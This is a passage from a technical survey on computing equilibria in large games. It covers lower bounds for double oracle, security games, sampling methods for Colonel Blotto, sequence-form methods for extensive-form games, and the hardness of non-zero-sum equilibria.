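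Best-response oracles help little here, because height look-ups can simulate them. If the opponent's list does not contain the peak, the highest string on the list has a higher neighbour, and that neighbour beats everything on the list. This is the best possible result for either player, so the oracle may return the highest string among the listed ones and their neighbours. The same rule is correct if the list contains the peak, since the peak is then the best response. Simulating the oracle therefore takes d + 1 look-ups for each listed string. If an algorithm solved the game after writing far fewer than √N/d³ different strings into its queries, it would solve the puzzle with fewer look-ups than the puzzle requires.

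An oracle call therefore does no more than one step of hill climbing from each listed string. When double oracle starts with the same string on both lists, it performs hill climbing, and its highest string rises by at most one step per round.

The equilibrium in this game uses one action per player, so the theorems on small supports hold but don't help. One oracle call per player is enough to confirm the peak once it is known, so the only difficulty is finding it.

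The argument depends on how the oracle breaks ties. The peak is a best response to every list, and an oracle that returned it would solve the game in one call. Hazan and Koren allow any tie-breaking rule, so their theorem covers algorithms that must work with every correct oracle, including the least helpful one.

### How large the bound is

The logarithmic factors weaken the bound considerably. For N = 2⁴⁰, √N is about a million, but √N/(log N)³, with logarithms to base 2, is about 16. For N = 2¹⁰⁰, the two values are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ and 1.1 billion. The bound also includes a constant factor that the proof does not specify, so the theorem as proved excludes hardly anything for N = 2⁴⁰.

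Hazan and Koren also prove a cleaner bound for a player who wants small regret. They divide the N actions into √N blocks of √N actions each and pick one good action at random in each block. The learner's loss in a round is 0 if both players use good actions and the learner's comes from the same block as the opponent's or a later one, and 1 otherwise. The opponent plays the good action of each block in order, starting with the first.

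The good action of the last block would never have lost. But the learner sees each good action only after the opponent has played it, and by then it loses to the next one. The oracle doesn't help, because it can always answer a query correctly with an action on the opponent's list. So the learner has to search a block before the opponent reaches it. To bring the average regret below 1/2, the learner must touch at least √N/4 different actions on average, which is 262,144 for N = 2⁴⁰ and 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for N = 2¹⁰⁰.

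These bounds count every action that an algorithm writes into a query, so they do not rule out an algorithm that makes few calls with very long lists. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) also bounds the number of calls, for oracles whose answers may be worse than the best by up to ζ. Against a σ-smooth opponent, the learner needs at least on the order of ζ²/√σ calls, up to logarithmic factors. With an exact oracle, it needs total time at least on the order of 1/√σ, again up to logarithmic factors, to keep its average regret below 1/200.

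Restricting players to smooth strategies, which made random sampling work, replaces N with 1/σ in the lower bound, but the bound still grows with the square root of 1/σ. With unlimited computing power, the number of rounds needed would grow only with log(1/σ).

### The bigger-number game

Zhang and Sandholm asked whether double oracle can be slow even when the equilibrium uses very few actions and an approximate answer is enough. Their main example is a variant of the bigger-number game. Each player names a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the larger number wins 1 from the other, or 2 if the numbers differ by exactly one, and equal numbers tie. The only equilibrium is for both players to name n − 1.

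Let both lists start with 0. Against 0, the number 1 earns 2 and every larger number earns 1, so both oracles return 1. When the lists contain 0 to t, both players choose t, because every other listed number loses to it, and both oracles return t + 1. With n = 8, double oracle solves eight restricted games. Their solutions have exploitability 4, the maximum, in the first seven games and 0 in the last.

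With n = 2⁴⁰ the same run takes about 1.1 trillion restricted games. Starting from random numbers still leaves an average of at least n/3 rounds, or about 370 billion, because the higher of the two starting numbers averages about 2n/3 and the highest listed number rises by at most one per round.

In every round, the restricted game has a unique equilibrium, and the bonus for winning by exactly one makes the best response unique too, so no tie-breaking rule can speed up the run. Without the bonus, every number above the opponent's would be an equally good response, and the speed would depend on which one the oracle returned. An oracle that always returned the next number would still need n rounds when starting from 0. One that picked at random among the winning numbers would reach the top after about 30 rounds on average for n = 2⁴⁰.

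The game also has a short description, which makes the failure more surprising than it would be in a game with a trillion unrelated actions. Each player names a 40-bit number one bit at a time, most significant bit first, without seeing the other's bits. The rules only need to track whether the numbers are equal so far, whether one player is ahead but may still finish ahead by exactly one (as 1000 does against 0111), or whether one is ahead by more. This takes a few states per bit, so about 200 states are enough to describe a game with 2⁴⁰ actions per player.

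This game is also hard for every oracle algorithm if the names of the actions are shuffled at random. Without the shuffling, an algorithm could try the top number, n − 1. Against any mixture whose highest number is m, the number m + 1 earns 1 plus the probability of m, and anything higher earns exactly 1, so the oracle never returns a number above m + 1. An algorithm that doesn't know the names can therefore move up only by guessing them or by gaining at most one place per call. After G guesses and C calls, it has found the top number only if some guess landed within C places of it, which has probability at most about GC/n. If guesses and calls together number √n, this probability is at most about 1/4.

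An algorithm cannot skip the search for the top number, because a strategy that names it with probability q loses at least 1 − q on average to an opponent who always names it. Finding even a rough equilibrium therefore takes at least on the order of √N guesses or calls. The proof does not rely on ties, and the bound has no logarithmic factors. At a thousand guesses or calls per second, √N of them take about 17 minutes for N = 2⁴⁰ and about 36,000 years for N = 2¹⁰⁰.

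### What the double-oracle bounds assume

Zhang and Sandholm prove five such results, each for a game whose size grows linearly or polynomially in k while the number of rounds grows as 2ᵏ. In the table, a *visible* game is one whose players always know its current state, and a *tree* game is one in which each state can arise in only one way. "Least helpful" means that the result assumes whichever option keeps double oracle running longest.

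| Game | Type | Starting actions | Ties | Equilibrium actions per player | Errors excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String guessing | zero-sum, visible | any | any | 2ᵏ | only below about 2⁻ᵏ |
| Bigger number, with bonus | zero-sum, not visible | random | any | 1 | below a constant |
| Bigger number, no bonus | zero-sum, visible | random | least helpful best responses | 1 | below a constant |
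| Incrementing game | not zero-sum, tree | least helpful | least helpful restricted equilibria | 1 | below order 1/k |
| k small contests | zero-sum, visible, tree | least helpful | least helpful in both | 2 | below 2/k |

Only the first two bounds hold regardless of how ties are broken. The string-guessing bound applies only to an exact or nearly exact equilibrium, so the bigger-number game with the bonus is the strongest example in the table.

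In the incrementing game, each player picks a number. If one number is larger by exactly one, the player who picked it gains a little and the opponent loses more. If the numbers are equal, both players get zero, and for every other pair both players lose. Each pair of equal numbers is therefore an equilibrium of its restricted game, and the best response to it is the next number.

The last game depends most heavily on ties between best responses. Chance picks one of k contests, both players see which, and each chooses 0 or 1. In contest 1, the second player wins if the choices differ. In any other contest, the second player wins only by choosing 1 when the first player chooses 0. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1. An action is a plan for all k contests, so each player has 2ᵏ actions. In one equilibrium, both players toss a coin in contest 1 and choose 1 in every other contest, so each uses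 only two plans.

Suppose that the first player starts with the plan "always 1" and the second with "always 0". Against "always 1", the second player can win only contest 1, and every plan that starts with 0 wins it. The least helpful oracle returns these plans one by one, in the order of the binary numbers they spell. The first player's oracle replies with a copy of the second player's current plan, which wins every contest against that plan but loses at least one to the next one.

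The gap between the bounds on the value stays at 2/k for at least 2^(k−1) rounds. For k = 40, the gap stays at 0.05 for at least about 550 billion rounds. The plan "0 in contest 1 and 1 elsewhere" is also a best response for the first player, and it beats all of those plans.

Zhang and Sandholm consider a simple fix, which is to add a new action only if it improves the player's payoff by at least some threshold α. The example with k contests no longer takes exponentially many rounds under this rule, because the second player's new plans improve nothing. The rule has no effect on the bigger-number games, where every addition that matters brings a large gain. It is not known whether the rule guarantees a polynomial number of rounds in zero-sum tree games. All known exponential examples for tree games need an unfavorable starting point and unfavorable tie-breaking.

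Another algorithm easily solves three of the five games: string guessing, the bigger-number game without the bonus and the k contests. These games are zero-sum and both players see the state, so the algorithm can work backwards from the end, solving one small linear program per state. The exponential bounds for these games apply specifically to double oracle, which would be a poor choice for solving them.

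Given a rule that uses only the restricted game, Zhang and colleagues build a game against it, one action at a time. Each new action beats the mixture the rule has just produced but is not a best response to any earlier mixture, and the action that solves the game comes last. The equilibrium can use any odd number S of actions, and a rule with access to the whole game would need at most S + 2 rounds. This hard game depends on the rule, whereas the bigger-number game slows all such rules, because the oracle's answer is never more than one number ahead of the mixture.

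### When the best response is the hard part

All these results assume that an oracle call takes little computation, which is true in the bigger-number game. In other games, computing a best response is itself difficult. *Modelling Network Resilience* (Gutowski, Junosza-Szaniawski and colleagues, 2026) studies a game about telecommunication networks. A defender places k controllers on the nodes of a network, and an attacker deletes ℓ nodes. The defender scores one point for each remaining node that has a path to a controller.

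The attacker's best response is NP-hard even against a single, known placement. Gutowski and colleagues prove this from the problem of finding a *clique*, a set of t nodes in a graph that are all joined to each other. They build a network with one node for every node of the graph, all linked together, and one extra node for every edge, linked only to the edge's two endpoints. Every original node has a controller, so an extra node is cut off only if both its endpoints are deleted. With t = 3, deleting three original nodes cuts off three extra nodes if the deleted nodes form a triangle in the graph, and at most two otherwise. An attacker who could always find the best attack could therefore find a clique whenever one exists.

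Against a single attack, the defender can compute a best response in time proportional to the size of the network, by finding the connected pieces that the attack leaves and putting one controller in each of the k largest. But in double oracle the opponent plays a mixture of attacks, and the defender's problem is then NP-hard as well.

The proof uses *set cover*, the problem of choosing h sets that together contain every element of a given collection. It represents each set as a node, links every pair of nodes, and represents each element as an attack that deletes the nodes of all sets not containing it. The surviving nodes are still linked to each other, so one controller among them saves them all. The h controllers therefore save every surviving node in every attack only if their sets cover all the elements.

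Integer-programming solvers may still work on practical networks, as in the Mumbai checkpoint game, and Gutowski and colleagues give polynomial methods for the attacker's problem on some special networks. A hard best response also doesn't prove that the value of the game is hard to compute, since an algorithm might find the value without solving best-response problems. Gutowski and colleagues leave open whether the value is hard to compute with mixed strategies. They show that when the defender must commit to one placement, deciding whether some placement guarantees a given score against every attack is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that is probably harder than NP.

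Double oracle can also need a huge number of rounds on the same game. Suppose there are 2n nodes, all linked to each other, n of them hold controllers, and the attacker deletes n. The n remaining nodes survive unless the attacker deletes exactly the nodes that hold controllers. Gutowski and colleagues point out that optimal play must use every set of n nodes, so double oracle needs exponentially many rounds to find it. For n = 20 there are about 1.4 × 10¹¹ such sets.

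As in the string-guessing game, an even mixture over any ten sets comes close to the optimum, keeping at least 18 of the 20 remaining nodes on average. The exponential count is for the exact optimum, but the hardness of each call also applies to approximate methods that need exact best responses.

### Why the faster theorems still hold

These results do not contradict the faster methods, each of which uses something that the hard games or their oracles lack. Multiplicative weights needs a number of rounds proportional to ln N, but every round uses the payoffs of all N actions. *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games* (2024) studies an oracle that returns these payoffs for both players at once, so few calls are needed. For large enough games, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an ε-Nash equilibrium with fewer than about ε^(−2/3) calls, up to logarithmic factors, and a method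 by Karmarkar and colleagues nearly reaches this limit. For ε = 0.01, ε^(−2/3) is about 22.

The bound depends on the form of the oracle's input as well as its output. In the shuffled bigger-number game, the best response to the uniform mixture over all N numbers is the top number, so a single call would solve the game. Under Hazan and Koren's rules, that call takes N steps because the caller must write out the opponent's mixture action by action. The bound would not apply to an oracle that accepted a short description of the mixture, such as "toss a fair coin for each bit". The additive route game allows such a description, because the shortest-path routine needs only the probability of each road. Agarwal and colleagues avoid the bound by using a stronger oracle.

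Assos and colleagues use only ordinary best responses, but their bound on the number of rounds depends on the Littlestone dimension. They say their results justify the wide use of double oracle in practice. That is fair for games of small dimension, but not for the hard games, because their dimension has to grow with N, as it does in the simple bigger-number game.

The guarantees of online double oracle and virtual double oracle also hold on all these games, but the final list length k grows to N on the bigger-number game with the bonus when the algorithms start from 0. Any useful general bound on k would need an assumption about payoffs that excludes such games.

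## Games whose structure makes the oracle enough

The shuffled bigger-number game is hard because an action's name gives no information about its payoff. In the additive route game, however, a mixed strategy over a trillion routes affects the payoffs only through 1,640 road frequencies. A game with exponentially many actions can still be easy to solve when its payoffs depend on each action linearly and only through a short vector.

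### Security games

In a *security game*, a defender with limited resources protects some of n targets, and an attacker attacks one of them. A defender action is a set of targets that the defender can cover at the same time, written as a vector e of n zeros and ones. If the attacker attacks target i, the defender gets rᵢ when i is covered and a smaller amount cᵢ otherwise. In the zero-sum version, the attacker loses whatever the defender gets.

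Let xᵢ be the probability that the defender's mixed strategy covers target i, and yᵢ the probability that the attacker picks it. The defender's expected payoff is

Σᵢ yᵢ (rᵢxᵢ + cᵢ(1 − xᵢ)).

This is linear in the *coverage vector* x for fixed y, and linear in y for fixed x. Two defender strategies with the same coverage vector are interchangeable, even if they have no action in common. With 20 guards and 100 targets, the defender has about 5.4 × 10²⁰ actions, but a coverage vector has only 100 entries.

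The defender's best response to y is the action e with the largest total weight Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ, where wᵢ = yᵢ(rᵢ − cᵢ). How hard it is to find depends on which sets of targets the defender can cover. If each guard can protect any one target, the defender sorts the targets by weight and covers the top 20. If each guard can reach only some of the targets, this is a matching problem, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. If one guard can protect several targets at once, it becomes a maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard.

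Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, proved that solving a zero-sum security game is as hard as computing the defender's best response. For any fixed set of defender actions, one algorithm can solve the zero-sum games for all payoffs in time polynomial in n if and only if a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the defender's best response to every set of non-negative weights.

To get from best responses to an equilibrium, consider the attacker's linear program:

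minimise t + Σᵢ cᵢyᵢ subject to t ≥ Σᵢ (rᵢ − cᵢ)yᵢeᵢ for every defender action e,

where y is a probability distribution. It has n + 1 unknowns and one constraint for each defender action. To test a proposed y and t, we call the best-response oracle with the weights (rᵢ − cᵢ)yᵢ. If the total weight of its answer is above t, that answer is a violated constraint. Otherwise no constraint is violated, because no other action has a larger total. A subroutine that either accepts a point or returns a violated constraint is called a *separation oracle*. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver showed that a polynomial-time separation oracle is enough to solve a linear program and its dual in polynomial time, however many constraints there are. They used the ellipsoid method, which keeps an ellipsoid around the solution and cuts it down with each violated constraint. The number of cuts depends on the number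 of unknowns and the size of the input numbers. The dual solution is the defender's strategy, and some optimal strategy mixes at most n + 1 actions.

The other direction is more surprising, because a solver for games only returns equilibria and the best-response problem allows any weights. Xu uses the solver to test whether a given coverage vector x is feasible. Build a game in which covering target i earns 1/xᵢ and leaving it uncovered earns 0. A defender whose actual coverage is z then earns zᵢ/xᵢ when the attacker picks target i, so the value of the game is at least 1 exactly when some feasible z covers every target at least as often as x does. (Targets with xᵢ = 0 get payoffs of 2 and 1 instead.)

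For example, suppose a patrol can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3. For x = (0.5, 1, 0.5), choosing each patrol with probability 0.5 earns 1 at every target, so x is feasible. For x = (0.6, 1, 0.6), the defender can guarantee at most 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83, so x is infeasible. Another theorem of Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver turns such a feasibility test into an algorithm that maximises any linear function over the feasible set, and computing a best response is such a maximisation. The test also accepts vectors that cover less than a feasible one, but these do not change the maximum because the weights are non-negative.

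The √N lower bound of Hazan and Koren does not apply here because it relies on games in which short vectors cannot represent the actions. In the bigger-number game with the bonus, the payoff matrix has rank at least N − 2, so no vector much shorter than N can represent an action. In a security game with 100 targets, the rank is at most 100 because the attacker has only 100 actions. An algorithm for a security game must know which targets each returned action covers and the payoffs at each target, which a black-box oracle would not reveal. The oracle can then take n weights as input instead of a growing list of the opponent's actions.

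The equivalence concerns whole families of games, and a single game in a family can be much easier to solve than its best-response problem. In Xu's example, every two nodes of a network are linked, and the links are the targets, all worth the same. Each guard stands on a node and covers all its links. Finding the best nodes for k guards under arbitrary link weights is NP-hard, but in this game choosing k nodes uniformly at random is optimal by symmetry. With 10 nodes and 3 guards, this covers each link with probability 24/45, and if the attacker picks a link uniformly at random, no choice of 3 nodes covers it with higher probability.

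Xu extends the theorem to security games that are not zero-sum. If the defender commits to a mixed strategy that the attacker observes, a linear program for each of the n targets finds the best commitment that makes the attacker choose that target. The defender then picks the best of these n commitments. Each program can be solved using only the same best-response oracle.

The theorem does not cover an attacker who chooses a route and loses if the defender intercepts it at any point, because the payoff is not linear in the coverage of the roads. The route game with arrests has the same obstacle, since being caught counts only once.

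### Sampling from weights that nobody stores

In the *Colonel Blotto* game, two commanders divide their soldiers among several battlefields, and the one with more soldiers on a battlefield wins its value. With 100 soldiers and 10 battlefields, each commander has about 4.3 trillion allocations. Multiplicative weights needs few rounds but normally updates the weight of every action. It can avoid that here because the payoff of an allocation is a sum over the battlefields.

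For each battlefield h and each number s, let G_h(s) be the total payoff that s soldiers on battlefield h would have earned in the rounds so far. A player needs 10 × 101 = 1,010 of these numbers. With learning rate η, the weight of an allocation (s₁, …, s₁₀) is

e^(η(G₁(s₁) + … + G₁₀(s₁₀))) = g₁(s₁) · … · g₁₀(s₁₀), where g_h(s) = e^(ηG_h(s)).

The weight is a product with one factor per battlefield, so the total weight of all allocations can be computed one battlefield at a time. Let F_h(m) be the total weight of all ways to place m soldiers on the first h battlefields. Then F₁ = g₁, and

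F_h(m) = Σ g_h(s) · F_(h−1)(m − s), summed over s from 0 to m.

The table of these totals also has 1,010 entries, and each is a sum of at most 101 products, so a program fills it in about 10⁵ steps. To draw an allocation, the program puts s soldiers on the last battlefield with probability g₁₀(s) · F₉(100 − s)/F₁₀(100), then divides the remaining soldiers among the first nine battlefields in the same way. The resulting allocation has exactly the multiplicative-weights distribution.

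Suppose there are two soldiers and three battlefields, the opponent has played (1, 1, 0) once, ties earn nothing, and η is such that each past win doubles an allocation's weight. Of the six allocations, (1, 1, 0) wins nothing and has weight 1, and the other five each win one battlefield and have weight 2, so the total weight is 11. The recursion gives the same total, 1 · F₂(2) + 2 · F₂(1) + 2 · F₂(0) = 5 + 4 + 2, so the third battlefield gets zero, one or two soldiers with probabilities 5/11, 4/11 and 2/11.

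*Sampling Equilibria* (Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) builds its algorithms on this idea. Each player samples one allocation per round instead of playing the whole mixture, and the output for each player is the list of sampled allocations, all equally likely. Sampling adds some random error to the regret. For 100 soldiers on 10 battlefields and payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, 12,000 rounds are enough to bring the exploitability to 0.1 with probability above 99%. That takes about 2.4 billion steps for both players, typically seconds on a laptop. The earlier exact algorithm has a worst-case bound of order n¹³k¹⁴ for n soldiers and k battlefields, which is 10⁴⁰ here.

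When an army is very large, even a table with n columns is too big. But an extra soldier never hurts, so F_h(m) never decreases as m grows. A step function that jumps only when F_h(m) has grown by a small factor therefore approximates it closely. Beaglehole and colleagues store and compute with only the jumps, so the running time depends on log n instead of n.

| Game | Earlier exact method | Sampling, approximate |
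|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto (n soldiers, k battlefields) | n¹³k¹⁴ | k⁴ log⁴ n |
| Security game on a matroid (n targets, k guards) | n⁴k² | k³ log³ n |
| Ranking duel (n items) | n¹² | n⁹ |

The table leaves out constants and the dependence on the error ε, which is ε⁻⁶ for Blotto and ε⁻⁴ for the other two. For 10 battlefields and ε = 0.1, the log n version becomes faster than the full-table version only at several hundred million soldiers, if the constants are similar. Several kinds of troops also make each round slow, because the algorithm's table then needs a dimension for each kind. With three kinds and 100 units of each, the bound is more than 10¹³ steps per round.

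The security games in the table use a different sampler. A *matroid* is a family of feasible sets with an exchange property: if one feasible set is larger than another, some element of the larger set can join the smaller one without making it infeasible. Examples are all sets of at most k targets and all sets of network links that contain no loop. Counting the largest feasible sets exactly is intractable for matroids in general, so a table like the one for Blotto is not available. Instead, the program starts with any feasible set of k targets, removes one at random, and adds a replacement with probability proportional to its weight. After a number of swaps roughly proportional to k, the set has nearly the distribution that multiplicative weights requires. Mathematicians proved this fast convergence in 2019.

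The same local moves work badly in Blotto. A commander who has k more soldiers than the opponent and knows the opponent's allocation can win every battlefield by placing one more soldier than the opponent on each. Reaching that allocation requires coordinated changes on all the battlefields, but a local move changes only a few. In the simulations of Beaglehole and colleagues, the local chain converged very slowly even for small armies.

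In the *ranking duel*, two search engines each rank n pages, a random query picks one page, and the engine that ranked it higher wins. An assignment of pages to ranks is a matching, and a known but slow Markov chain samples weighted matchings. The method's running time has a factor of n⁹, which is 10¹⁸ at n = 100, and Beaglehole and colleagues concede that the method is not practical. They also point to an older learning rule for matchings that takes about n⁴ steps per round.

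These methods require more than a black-box oracle. The payoff must be a known sum over the parts of an action, and there must be a fast way to sample actions whose weights are products over the parts. A fast sampler is at least as powerful as a best-response oracle, because with a very large learning rate it nearly always returns an action that has done best so far. For Blotto, replacing the sums in the recursion with maxima and the products with sums of payoffs gives the best response directly.

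### Blotto with divisible armies

In the original Colonel Blotto game, budgets are divisible, like money. Bichler and Ghosh (2026) showed in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* that allowing only multiples of a small unit and then using an algorithm for whole soldiers can fail, however small the unit is.

Their example has two battlefields, each worth 1/2. The stronger player has 3q units and the weaker has 2q, for any whole number q ≥ 3. In one exact equilibrium of the whole-unit game, the stronger player bids q − 1, q + 1, 2q or 2q + 1 on the first battlefield with probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/6, and puts the rest on the second. The weaker player earns 1/3. But a weaker player who can split a unit can bid q − 1/2 on the first battlefield and q + 1/2 on the second, winning them with probabilities 1/3 and 1/2. This earns 5/12, a gain of 1/12. A finer grid does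 not remove the gain, because the weaker player can still bid between two grid points, however close together they are. The payoffs jump at ties, so the convergence theorem of Adam and colleagues for continuous games does not apply.

Bichler and Ghosh gave the first algorithm for arbitrary budgets that finds an ε-Nash equilibrium of the divisible game in time polynomial in the input length and 1/ε. The battlefields may have different values, but each must be worth the same to both players. If a player's strategy uses finitely many bids on each battlefield, the opponent only has to consider matching one of these bids or just exceeding it. A combination of such replies, one per battlefield, fits the opponent's budget if the matched and exceeded bids add up to less than the budget, or to exactly the budget if none has to be exceeded. The algorithm therefore gives one player allocations built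 from a finite list of candidate bids, and gives the other an allocation for every combination of replies that fits the budget.

Both sets are too large to list. The algorithm runs multiplicative weights on the bid distributions of individual battlefields, and a dynamic program picks complete allocations that stay within the budget and follow those distributions closely. For n battlefields, it takes on the order of n + m²/ε⁵ arithmetic operations, up to logarithmic factors, where m is the smaller of n and 1/ε. With ten battlefields and ε = 0.1, m²/ε⁵ is 10⁷.

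If the smaller budget is a fraction b of the larger one and no battlefield holds more than b/2 of the total value, their second algorithm finds an exact equilibrium in time proportional to n. With ten equal battlefields, this condition holds whenever the weaker player has at least a fifth of the stronger player's budget. With the larger budget and the total value both scaled to 1, the stronger player's bid on a battlefield of value v is uniform between 0 and 2v. The weaker player's bid has the same distribution with probability b and is zero otherwise. Each player's bids add up to their budget on average, but independent draws would often exceed it. The algorithm correlates the draws so that the total equals the budget every time. An earlier method did this only approximately, in time of order n² + ε⁻⁴ up to a logarithmic factor.

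For whole soldiers, the sampling method remains the relevant one, since the new guarantees concern divisible budgets.

### Games played in several moves

In poker, an action in the sense used so far is a complete plan that gives a move for every situation the player might face. These situations are called *decision points* here and information sets in the literature. Each one groups together all the states of the game that look the same to the player, such as those that differ only in the opponent's cards. If chance picks one of 40 rock-paper-scissors tables and both players see which, each player has 40 decision points and 3⁴⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ plans.

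By Kuhn's theorem, players who never forget what they did or saw can replace any mixture of plans with an equivalent strategy that chooses at random separately at each decision point. In the 40-table game, such a strategy is 40 distributions over three throws. In a longer game, however, the expected payoff contains products of a player's own probabilities at successive decision points, so it is not linear in them and linear programming does not apply directly.

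The *sequence form*, which Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel developed in the 1990s, removes these products by changing the variables. For each sequence σ of a player's own moves, let r(σ) be the product of the probabilities of those moves. Suppose a poker player raises with probability 1/2 and calls a re-raise with probability 1/3. Then r(raise) = 1/2, r(raise, call) = 1/6 and r(raise, fold) = 1/3. The last two add up to the first, and in general the strategies are exactly the non-negative vectors r that satisfy two kinds of linear constraint:

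- r = 1 for the empty sequence;
- at every decision point, the values of r for the sequences that extend σ by one move add up to r(σ), where σ is the sequence leading there.

The expected payoff is

Σ g(σ₁, σ₂) r₁(σ₁) r₂(σ₂), summed over pairs of sequences,

where g(σ₁, σ₂) adds up the payoffs of the endings that the two sequences reach, each multiplied by the probability of the chance events along the way. This is linear in each player's vector, just like the payoff in a security game. The resulting linear program grows in proportion to the *game tree*, which has one node for every possible history of play. In the 40-table game, each player has only 121 sequences, including the empty one.

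The tree can still be too large for a linear program, since it grows exponentially with the number of moves in the game. Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues therefore run double oracle on sequences in *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (2014). They use the sequence-form program to solve a restricted game that allows only the sequences found so far. They then search the full tree for a best response for each player and add its sequences to the restricted game. Every round but the last adds at least one new sequence, so the number of rounds is at most about the number of sequences in the tree.

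Unlike a complete plan, a list of sequences may not cover every situation, so one player's new sequence may lead to a point where the other has no listed move. Bošanský and colleagues handle this with a default rule, such as always taking the first legal move. The restricted game ends at that point, and its payoff is what the player to move would get by following the default rule against a best-responding opponent. That player can guarantee at least this much in the full game, so the restricted game never overstates what the player can get there.

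*XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adds more to the restricted game in each round. At every decision point, that game allows any move that some plan found so far makes there. If the first two plans at the 40 tables are "rock everywhere" and "paper everywhere", double oracle on plans can only mix those two. XDO can mix rock and paper separately at each table, which covers 2⁴⁰ plans. A best response that improves on the restricted equilibrium must use a new move at some decision point, so the number of rounds is at most the number of decision points of both players, counting the ends of the game as decision points too.

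Suppose one player chooses one of two tables, both see the choice, and they play rock-paper-scissors there. A plan for the other player names a throw for each table, so there are nine plans. In experiments by McAleer and colleagues, double oracle on plans listed all nine in 122 of 150 runs from random starting plans. An algorithm that handles each table separately needs at most three throws at each.

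Double oracle on plans can take exponentially many rounds in Zhang and Sandholm's game of k small contests, but mixing at every decision point takes far fewer because each player has only two possible moves in each contest. With 40 contests, each player starts with one move per contest and can add at most the other, so there are at most 80 additions across both players and 81 restricted games, however ties are broken. McAleer and colleagues also prove that XDO needs at most 2n rounds for any number of contests when each contest is the same matching game with n options.

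A small number of rounds does not guarantee a small amount of work. XDO solves its restricted games approximately, usually with *counterfactual regret minimisation*, which runs a separate small regret learner at every decision point. Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games*, point out that XDO halves the permitted error each time the restricted game grows. The learner's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, so each halving quadruples the steps. After 20 expansions, the last restricted game needs about 10¹² times as many steps as the first, before counting its larger size. Their method, *periodic double oracle*, instead computes best responses after a fixed number of learning steps, and they prove that its total work is polynomial in the number of decision points. The exponential growth in XDO's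 work therefore comes from its stopping rule, not from mixing at every decision point.

Besides an oracle, all these methods need the rules of the game, including the legal moves at each decision point, what each player has seen, and the payoffs at the end. Their guarantees are polynomial in the size of the game tree, which may be exponential in the length of the rules. In the bigger-number game with 40-bit numbers, about 200 states describe the rules. But the players choose their bits without seeing the opponent's, so each combination of a player's own earlier bits is a separate decision point. Each player has about 1.1 trillion decision points, as many as there are numbers to choose from, and the bound on the number of rounds is no better than the one for ordinary double oracle.

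## Games that are not zero-sum

In a variant of the two-road game, both players earn 3 if they meet on the upper road, 1 if they meet on the lower road, and nothing if they miss each other. The table of numbers is the same as in the original game, but one player no longer pays the other, so both want to meet.

The new game has three equilibria. In the first, both players go up and earn 3 each. In the second, both go down and earn 1 each, and a player who switches alone earns nothing. In the third, each goes up with probability 1/4, and they earn 3/4 each on average. In a zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, and one player's strategy from any equilibrium forms an equilibrium with the other player's strategy from any other. Here, if one player goes up and the other goes down, both earn nothing, even though each has played a strategy from an equilibrium.

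### What double oracle still guarantees

If a program could solve every restricted game exactly, double oracle would still end at a Nash equilibrium of the full game, because it stops only when no player has a better action outside the lists. The earlier limit of 2N − 1 restricted games still holds for two players, and with k players it becomes k(N − 1) + 1. The oracle calls still give the exact amount each player could gain, so a program can stop as soon as all the gains are below ε.

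However, the bracket L ≤ v ≤ U no longer applies. The quality of a strategy now depends on what the other player does, so a program has to store pairs of strategies and can no longer combine the players' best strategies from different rounds.

Double oracle may also stop at a poor equilibrium. If both lists start with the lower road, both players go down in the restricted equilibrium. Going down is the best response to going down, so the algorithm stops after one round with a payoff of 1 for each player and never finds the upper road. When a restricted game has several equilibria, the solver's choice among them determines which actions the oracles return. The number of rounds can also be exponential, as in Zhang and Sandholm's incrementing game.

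### Solving the restricted game

The larger problem is that no known algorithm solves every restricted game quickly. In an equilibrium, each action either is a best response or has probability zero. If we know each player's support, the set of actions played with positive probability, a linear program can find the probabilities. But a player with 1,000 listed actions has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible supports, and outside zero-sum games, no known linear program avoids having to choose the supports first.

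Complexity theorists place the problem in the class *PPAD*, which contains the search problems that reduce to the following one. A short program describes an enormous network of one-way paths by giving the nodes before and after any node. Given the start of one path, the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. Such a node must exist, because a path in a finite network has to end somewhere, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class.

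Finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete if ε shrinks like one over a power of N. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and Chen, Deng and Teng, published the proofs in 2009. According to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026), Bilò and Mavronicolas proved that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in symmetric games whose payoffs are all 0 or 1. Solving the restricted games took almost none of the running time in the robot game of McMahan and colleagues, but outside zero-sum games it can become the bottleneck even when the oracle is fast.

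### Trying every short list

Two oracle calls are enough to find a very rough equilibrium of a two-player game, whatever N is. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let i be any action of the first player, j the second player's best response to i, and k the first player's best response to j. The second player plays j, and the first plays i or k with probability 1/2 each. The first player already plays a best response half the time, so switching gains at most 1/2. The second player's j is best against i, so switching can gain only when the first player plays k, which also limits the gain to 1/2. This is therefore a 1/2-Nash equilibrium. Hémon, de Rougemont and Santha showed how to turn an α-Nash algorithm for r players into a 1/(2 − α)-Nash algorithm for r + 1 players, which gives 2/3 for three players and 3/4 for four.

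For any smaller ε, a program can always find an ε-Nash equilibrium, though slowly, by trying every pair of lists of s actions, where s is of order log N/ε². This works because Lipton and colleagues proved that some ε-Nash equilibrium consists of two uniform mixtures over such lists.

1. There are Nˢ lists for each player, and therefore N²ˢ pairs.
2. To test a pair, the program computes the payoff of each of the N actions against the opponent's list, which takes about 2Ns look-ups for both players.
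3. The total is about N²ˢ · 2Ns steps. Putting in s gives N^(O(log N/ε²)).

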